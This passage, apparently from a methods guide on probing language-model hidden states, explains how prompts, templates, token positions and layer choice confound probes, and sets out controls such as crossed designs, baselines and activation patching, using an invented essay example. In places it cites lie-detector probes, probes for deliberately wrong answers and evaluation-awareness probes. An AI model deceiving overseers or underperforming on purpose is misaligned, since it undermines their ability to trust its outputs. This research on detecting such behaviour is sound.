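A probe trained on bare statements can do badly on chat responses for reasons other than the missing chat template. In the role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues, moving the bare-statement probe from the final token of each statement to the end-of-turn marker raised its score from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the chat template to the training data did not raise it further. In Gemma 3 27B, the original bare-statement probe outscored the chat-format probe, 0.840 to 0.735.

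The apparent effect of a change in format can also reverse depending on which tokens the probe uses. One small test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct measured whether probes trained on role-played deception could detect deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers. Rewriting every response as a fixed sentence containing only the chosen answer had opposite effects on a probe that averaged over the whole response and one that averaged over its last four tokens.

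| Tokens averaged | Original responses, AUROC | Fixed sentence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Last four tokens | 0.58 | 0.39 |

In preliminary tests on two other models, removing only the markup tags from the responses made little difference. The fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so the result can't be attributed to format alone. But a researcher who tried only one way of averaging would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about the rewrite.

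### Thinking about something else

An instruction can also add content unrelated to the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or told them not to think about that word. The models wrote the same sentence either way, so a difference in their hidden states must have come from the instruction.

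Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the written sentence and a vector for the unrelated word. The vector came from hidden states recorded when the model was about to talk about that word. As a baseline, Lindsey used vectors for other words that the prompt didn't mention.

In all nine production models, the similarity was above the baseline when the prompt said to think about the word, and higher than when it said not to. In most of them, it was above the baseline even when the prompt said not to think about the word. A probe for aquariums could therefore respond to an unrelated sentence, even after the model was told not to think about aquariums. For the same reason, telling the essay scorer to ignore the assignment is a poor substitute for removing it.

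The gap between the two conditions depended on the request, not just on positive or negative wording. In Claude Opus 4.1, it was much smaller or absent when the prompt replaced the request with a remark, either "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that also processes images. The model was instructed either to imagine a concept other than the pictured object or not to think about that concept. It then produced the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a…", ending with the name of the pictured object. At layers 37 to 61, the hidden states were closer to the other concept under "imagine" than under the instruction not to think about it for 95% to 99% of the concepts tested. For a third concept that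 neither instruction mentioned, the share was between 35% and 59%, and neither instruction had a consistent advantage.

The effect also depends on the layer. In the Claude models, the gap between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. The similarity had returned to the baseline by the final layer of Opus 4.1, so a probe there would have missed the unrelated word. In the Claude 3 models, the similarity was still above the baseline at that point.

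## Controls that separate the text from the instruction, with a worked example

In many of the experiments above, something else changed along with the prompt, such as the label, the length of the input or the token the probe read. Any of these changes can be mistaken for an effect of the instruction. The controls below start with the dataset, because later controls can't correct a flaw in it, and end with interventions on the model.

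### Pairing every text with every prompt

If every strong essay comes with one instruction and every weak essay with another, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Choosing a different layer won't help, since Usama and Chang could read the category of a system prompt at every layer. A crossed design fixes this by pairing every text with every prompt and keeping the text's label the same. With 500 essays and four inputs for each, this gives 2,000 examples, and the share of strong essays is the same under every prompt. All four copies of an essay must be in either the training data or the test data, not split between them.

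An essay's human grade may no longer be right if the essay follows another essay's assignment. An essay on phones, for example, is off topic after an assignment about school uniforms. When probing for grades, researchers can instead cross the essays with the instructions, and give each essay its own assignment, no assignment or filler. Mismatched assignments are useful when probing for relevance. If each essay appears once after its own assignment and once after another, and each assignment is equally often the right and the wrong one, neither the essay nor the assignment alone predicts the label. The probe can then succeed only if the hidden states carry information about how the two fit together.

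A crossed design removes the prompt as a cue, but the relation between a text and its prompt can still reveal the label. Von Klinski and colleagues test for this by reversing the usual correlation. In one test, the prompt asks a question such as "What is 7+6?" and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule by using round brackets, while a wrong answer follows it. The lie detector had stayed at about 0.90 when true and false answers shared a role prompt, but it scored 0.032 on this test, almost always ranking the wrong but compliant answer higher. Passing the reversed tests is not enough either, since another lie detector, in Gemma 4 31B, was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 on answers that shared a role prompt.

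### Baselines from the prompt and from the words

For a prompt-only baseline, the researcher removes the essay, runs the model on what remains, and trains a probe to predict the grade. In a fully crossed design, the probe should perform at chance. A higher score usually means that the design is no longer fully crossed. For example, the researcher may have discarded inputs for which the model gave no valid answer, and so lost more weak essays under one prompt than under another.

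When the data are not crossed, the baseline measures how well the prompt alone predicts the label. If 65% of the essays on one assignment are strong and 35% on another, a probe that recognises only the assignment is right 65% of the time. In the training data that Natarajan and colleagues used, the system prompt determined the label, so a probe that recognised only the system prompt would be right every time.

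The next baseline uses the text's words without the model. Tsatsos turned each text into a list of word counts, gave less weight to words that occur in most texts, and fitted a logistic regression on the same training and test splits as the probe. A second version can use only the text's length.

Noël tested word counts and text length separately on a standard dataset for evaluation awareness, which contrasts multiple-choice questions with real user requests. Word counts alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone with 0.595. On a common set of harmful and harmless requests, word counts reached 0.993 and length 0.799. A high probe score on either dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the concept. The probe may still be detecting more than vocabulary, but these datasets can't show whether it is.

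Texts with misleading wording provide a better test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got the full label right 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best text-based baseline. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probe scored 60.5% and the baseline 38.6%. The probe's score fell by 33.5 points, which suggests that it had relied partly on wording, but its lead over the baseline grew from 8 points to 22.

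A baseline that uses only the essay's words and length gives the same result in every condition of a prompt ablation, because the essay doesn't change. It limits what a researcher can conclude from the probe's accuracy on the essay alone, but it does not explain a gain from adding the assignment. When the label is relevance, the baseline should also receive the assignment, because the number of words the two texts share may be enough to predict the label.

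### Matched filler and the same final token

Filler should match the prompt it replaces in number of tokens rather than words, because a tokenizer may split unusual words into several pieces. Poulis and colleagues matched their nonsense prefix to the real question this way. Matching the number of full stops and line breaks also helps, since these can act as attention sinks.

Every condition should also end in the same token, such as the end-of-turn marker that von Klinski and colleagues used. The words just before that token should match, because Poulis and colleagues found that the cue "Answer" changed their probe directions, whatever punctuation followed it.

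### Holding out whole templates and topics

A random split puts every template and topic in both the training and the test data, so a probe can rely on features specific to them and still appear to generalise. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary five-fold cross-validation on 29 combined datasets gave accuracies that varied by about ±0.01 between folds. When the probes were instead trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one, the standard deviation across test datasets was 0.25 to 0.30. The choice of test dataset affected the results more than the design of the probe did.

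Poulis and colleagues found a similar problem with probes on simple facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of the same form from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Testing only on statements without "not" would have hidden this reversal.

Testing on held-out topics can also strengthen the evidence for a probe. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for a model's preferences between tasks with a linear classifier trained on vectors from a separate text encoder. The probe did better on new tasks from familiar topics, and its advantage grew when both were trained on 13 topics and tested on the 14th.

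An essay study can hold out a template and an assignment together. Five templates and eight assignments make 40 combinations. To test on one combination, the researcher trains on the 28 that share neither its template nor its assignment and leaves out the 11 that share one of the two.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Suppose it predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It might use grammatical information in the hidden state, or it might identify the word and output the label it memorised for that word, such as "noun" for "table". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation by assigning each word a random part of speech and using the same label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. The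 probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

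All three are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify. A prompt could also make words easier to identify, so a study should report selectivity separately for each prompt condition.

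#### Random labels for whole texts

The method needs some adapting for essays. Each essay has one label and appears in either the training data or the test data, but not both, so no probe could learn a random label for each essay. The random labels have to be assigned to something that essays share.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning produce the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests whether a probe can identify the position. The second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher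 than the second control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

For essays, the assignment can replace position. Shuffling grades among essays on the same assignment preserves each assignment's share of strong essays. In the earlier example with shares of 65% and 35%, a control probe could reach 65% accuracy by recognising the assignment. If the real probe scored 72%, only the extra 7 points would come from telling apart essays on the same assignment.

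Shuffled labels also show how much of a score comes from picking the best layer. With 100 test essays, a useless probe's accuracy averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 32 independent useless probes would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still be large. Noël rebuilt published directions for evaluation awareness with randomly flipped labels and again kept the best layer. These meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

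*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label everywhere, when a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is then pure memorisation, which makes it a strange comparison for language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if it is accurate in the end. Waldis and colleagues found similar patterns with this measure and with accuracy, so their main result does not depend on which one is used.

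### Transferred probes and causal tests

Retraining the probe for each prompt condition hides a shift or rotation of the hidden states, so the researcher should also test each probe in the other conditions without retraining it. These tests should run in both directions, because a probe trained with the instruction may work without it even if a probe trained without the instruction fails with it.

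None of this shows that the model uses the information. One way to test this is to block the essay's tokens from attending to the assignment, block attention elsewhere as a control, and see whether the model's own grades change. The grammar results of Waldis and colleagues suggest that a probe on the essay's tokens can miss the effect.

Activation patching gives more detail about where the effect lies. For the essay, it would work as follows.

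1. Run the model on the assignment and the essay, and save the essay tokens' hidden states at one layer.
2. Run it again with another text of the same length in place of the assignment.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the essay tokens' hidden states at that layer with the saved ones.

The outcome could be the difference between the model's logits for "4" and "3". (A logit is a token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.) The share of the effect that the patch restores is

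(patched − replaced) / (original − replaced)

Suppose the difference is 2.0 with the original assignment, 0.5 with the replacement and 1.4 after patching. The patch then restores (1.4 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 60% of the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure based on logits or log probabilities, because plain probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

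The direction of the patch also matters. Restoring the original grade shows that the patched states were sufficient to carry the effect. To test whether they were necessary, the researcher patches the states from the replacement run into the original run. The two tests can give different results, because the essay's tokens may be sufficient but not necessary if the last token can get the same information directly from the assignment.

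The replacement text also affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations. It recommends swapping tokens for similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make a model behave unusually. A different assignment of the same length is therefore a better replacement than random words.

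### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher has 400 test essays, half strong and half weak, and trains a separate probe at the last token for each of the four inputs. Every input ends in the same markers, and the prompt-only baseline scores 0.50. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
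| **Without the assignment** | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| **With the assignment** | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The main effect of each part is its average effect with and without the other part.

Assignment: [(0.76 − 0.70) + (0.78 − 0.71)] / 2 = 0.065

Instruction: [(0.71 − 0.70) + (0.78 − 0.76)] / 2 = 0.015

The interaction is the amount by which the instruction changes the assignment's effect.

Interaction: (0.78 − 0.71) − (0.76 − 0.70) = 0.01

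The probe's accuracy is 0.28 above chance with the full input and 0.20 above with the essay alone, so about 70% of its above-chance accuracy remains without the assignment or the request for a grade. This doesn't show that the model represents quality, because the probe may be relying on surface features of the essay. If a classifier using only word counts and length reached 0.64 accuracy, those features could explain all but 0.06 of the 0.20.

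Next, the researcher replaces the assignment with filler of the same length, without the instruction, and accuracy is 0.71. The extra tokens therefore account for about 0.01 of the assignment's 0.06 gain, and the assignment's content accounts for the other 0.05. Testing a mismatched assignment would help to explain that 0.05. If accuracy were still 0.76, the assignment would probably be acting as a cue that the text is a student essay. If accuracy were only 0.71, the model would probably be comparing the essay with the assignment it was written for.

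Finally, the probe trained on the full input scores 0.55 when tested on the essay alone, while a probe retrained on the essay alone scores 0.70. The information is therefore still present without the prompt, but the original probe can't decode it.

The transferred probe's AUROC would show whether its low accuracy comes from the threshold or the direction. For normally distributed scores, where AUROC is Φ(d / √2) as before, a probe with the best threshold has an accuracy of Φ(d / 2). An accuracy of 0.70 therefore corresponds to d = 1.05 and an AUROC of 0.77. If the transferred probe's AUROC is also about 0.77, only its threshold is wrong. If it is about 0.57, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.55, the old direction no longer separates the essays well.

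#### Uncertainty across essays

With 400 essays, the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 is four essays. Suppose adding the instruction corrects the probe on 22 essays and makes it wrong on 18. The standard error of the difference is about √(22 + 18) / 400 = 0.016, and the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, so the instruction may have no effect.

Suppose adding the assignment corrects the predictions for 44 of the 400 essays and makes 20 others wrong. Accuracy then rises by 0.06, with a standard error of about √64 / 400 = 0.02, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.10. So the assignment probably helps on essays like these.

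The interaction is much harder to measure. If the assignment's effects with and without the instruction each have a standard error of 0.02, and their errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.028. For an interaction of 0.01 to be twice its standard error, the researcher would need about 12,800 test essays.

A bootstrap gives such intervals without these formulas. Tsatsos drew a new test set from the original at random, so that some texts appeared twice and others not at all, and recomputed the result. After 1,000 repetitions, Tsatsos dropped the 25 lowest and 25 highest values, and the range of the rest was the 95% interval. In the essay study, each draw should keep an essay's four results together. The bootstrap leaves out the uncertainty from training the probes, so the researcher should also repeat the training. Waldis and colleagues trained each probe 20 times,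 using four splits of the data and five random seeds.

#### Uncertainty across templates

Suppose the figures above are averages over five templates, each with different wording for the assignment and the instruction. The table shows two ways the assignment's main effect could average 0.065.

| Template | Consistent effects | Inconsistent effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.110 |
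| 3 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.050 | −0.015 |
| **Average** | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| **95% interval for new templates' average** | 0.051 to 0.079 | −0.018 to 0.148 |

In the first case, the researcher can expect the assignment to help under other templates of the same kind. In the second, the average effect over all such templates could be zero, even though the interval across essays excluded zero. Testing more essays would not resolve this uncertainty, which comes from having only five templates.

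Noël gives a formula for this problem when the aim is to compare models. With k wordings and n blocks of test items, the reliability of the comparison is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

The terms are the variance between models (m), the variance from wordings that favour different models (mw), the variance from items that favour different models (mi), and the remainder (res). Adding items increases n but does not change σ²_mw/k. In Noël's data, σ²_mw was 13.4 times σ²_mi. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018 with one wording. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

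### From patterns to conclusions

The table lists the main patterns that an ablation can produce, assuming that the dataset has passed the earlier controls.

| Pattern | Likely conclusion | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is stable under retraining and transfer | The text's hidden states carry the label in much the same way with or without the prompt | Whether surface features explain the accuracy, and whether the model uses the information |
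| Accuracy is stable under retraining only | The information survives, but its direction or the threshold has changed | AUROC of the transferred probe, and whether the retrained probe relies on a different feature |
| Accuracy is lost without the task prompt | The label depends on facts in the task prompt, or the task prompt acts as a cue | A mismatched task prompt and matched filler |
| Accuracy is lost without the instruction | The model makes the label readable mainly when asked for it | Paraphrases, an unrelated instruction and a nonlinear probe |
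| The label is readable at the last token only | The information appears as the model prepares its answer | The final word of the text, in case averaging hid the information there |

"Lost" here means accuracy falls to chance or to the surface baseline. Most real results are partial, and one study can show several patterns. The invented essay example shows the second pattern, since the retrained probe works on the essay alone and the transferred probe does not. It also shows a mild version of the third.

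The position of the probe limits which patterns a study can find. For example, if the instruction comes after the essay in a causal model, the fourth pattern can appear only at tokens after the essay.

### What a report has to state

A reader can't judge an ablation without the exact input for every condition, including the template's markers, line breaks and any default system prompt. Noël implemented one published method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description but differing in details such as line breaks, whether long prompts were cut off and whether the start token was skipped. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the results, more than any other factor. The released code for one of the studies that Noël reanalysed contained two prompt formats and no record of which had produced the published figures. With one format, one model's score was 2.07 standard deviations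 above the level expected from random labels, and with the other it was 0.18 above.

The report should define the label just as precisely. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. In an essay study, "quality" might mean a raw grade, a rank within an assignment or a split into strong and weak essays, and the results could differ as much depending on which is used.

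Readers also need to know which token positions the probe used and how the researcher combined them. "The average hidden state" could cover only the essay, or also include the prompt or the start token, and each choice gives the probe different information.

The report should state how the layer was chosen, on which data, and whether it was chosen once or separately for each prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the best score on validation data from each probe's own training set. For two of the earlier lie detectors, this rule would have selected layers 4 and 5, so they used a separate role-play dataset for those detectors, which gave layers 22 and 36. The best layer can also change with the test items. When Noël resampled them, it typically moved across about a quarter of the network. Reporting results for every layer is therefore more informative than reporting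 only the best one.

Finally, studies should report each accuracy figure with the prompt used to train the probe, the prompt used to test it, and whether the probe's threshold was refitted in between. Without these details, "accuracy without the prompt" in the essay example could mean either 0.70 or 0.55.
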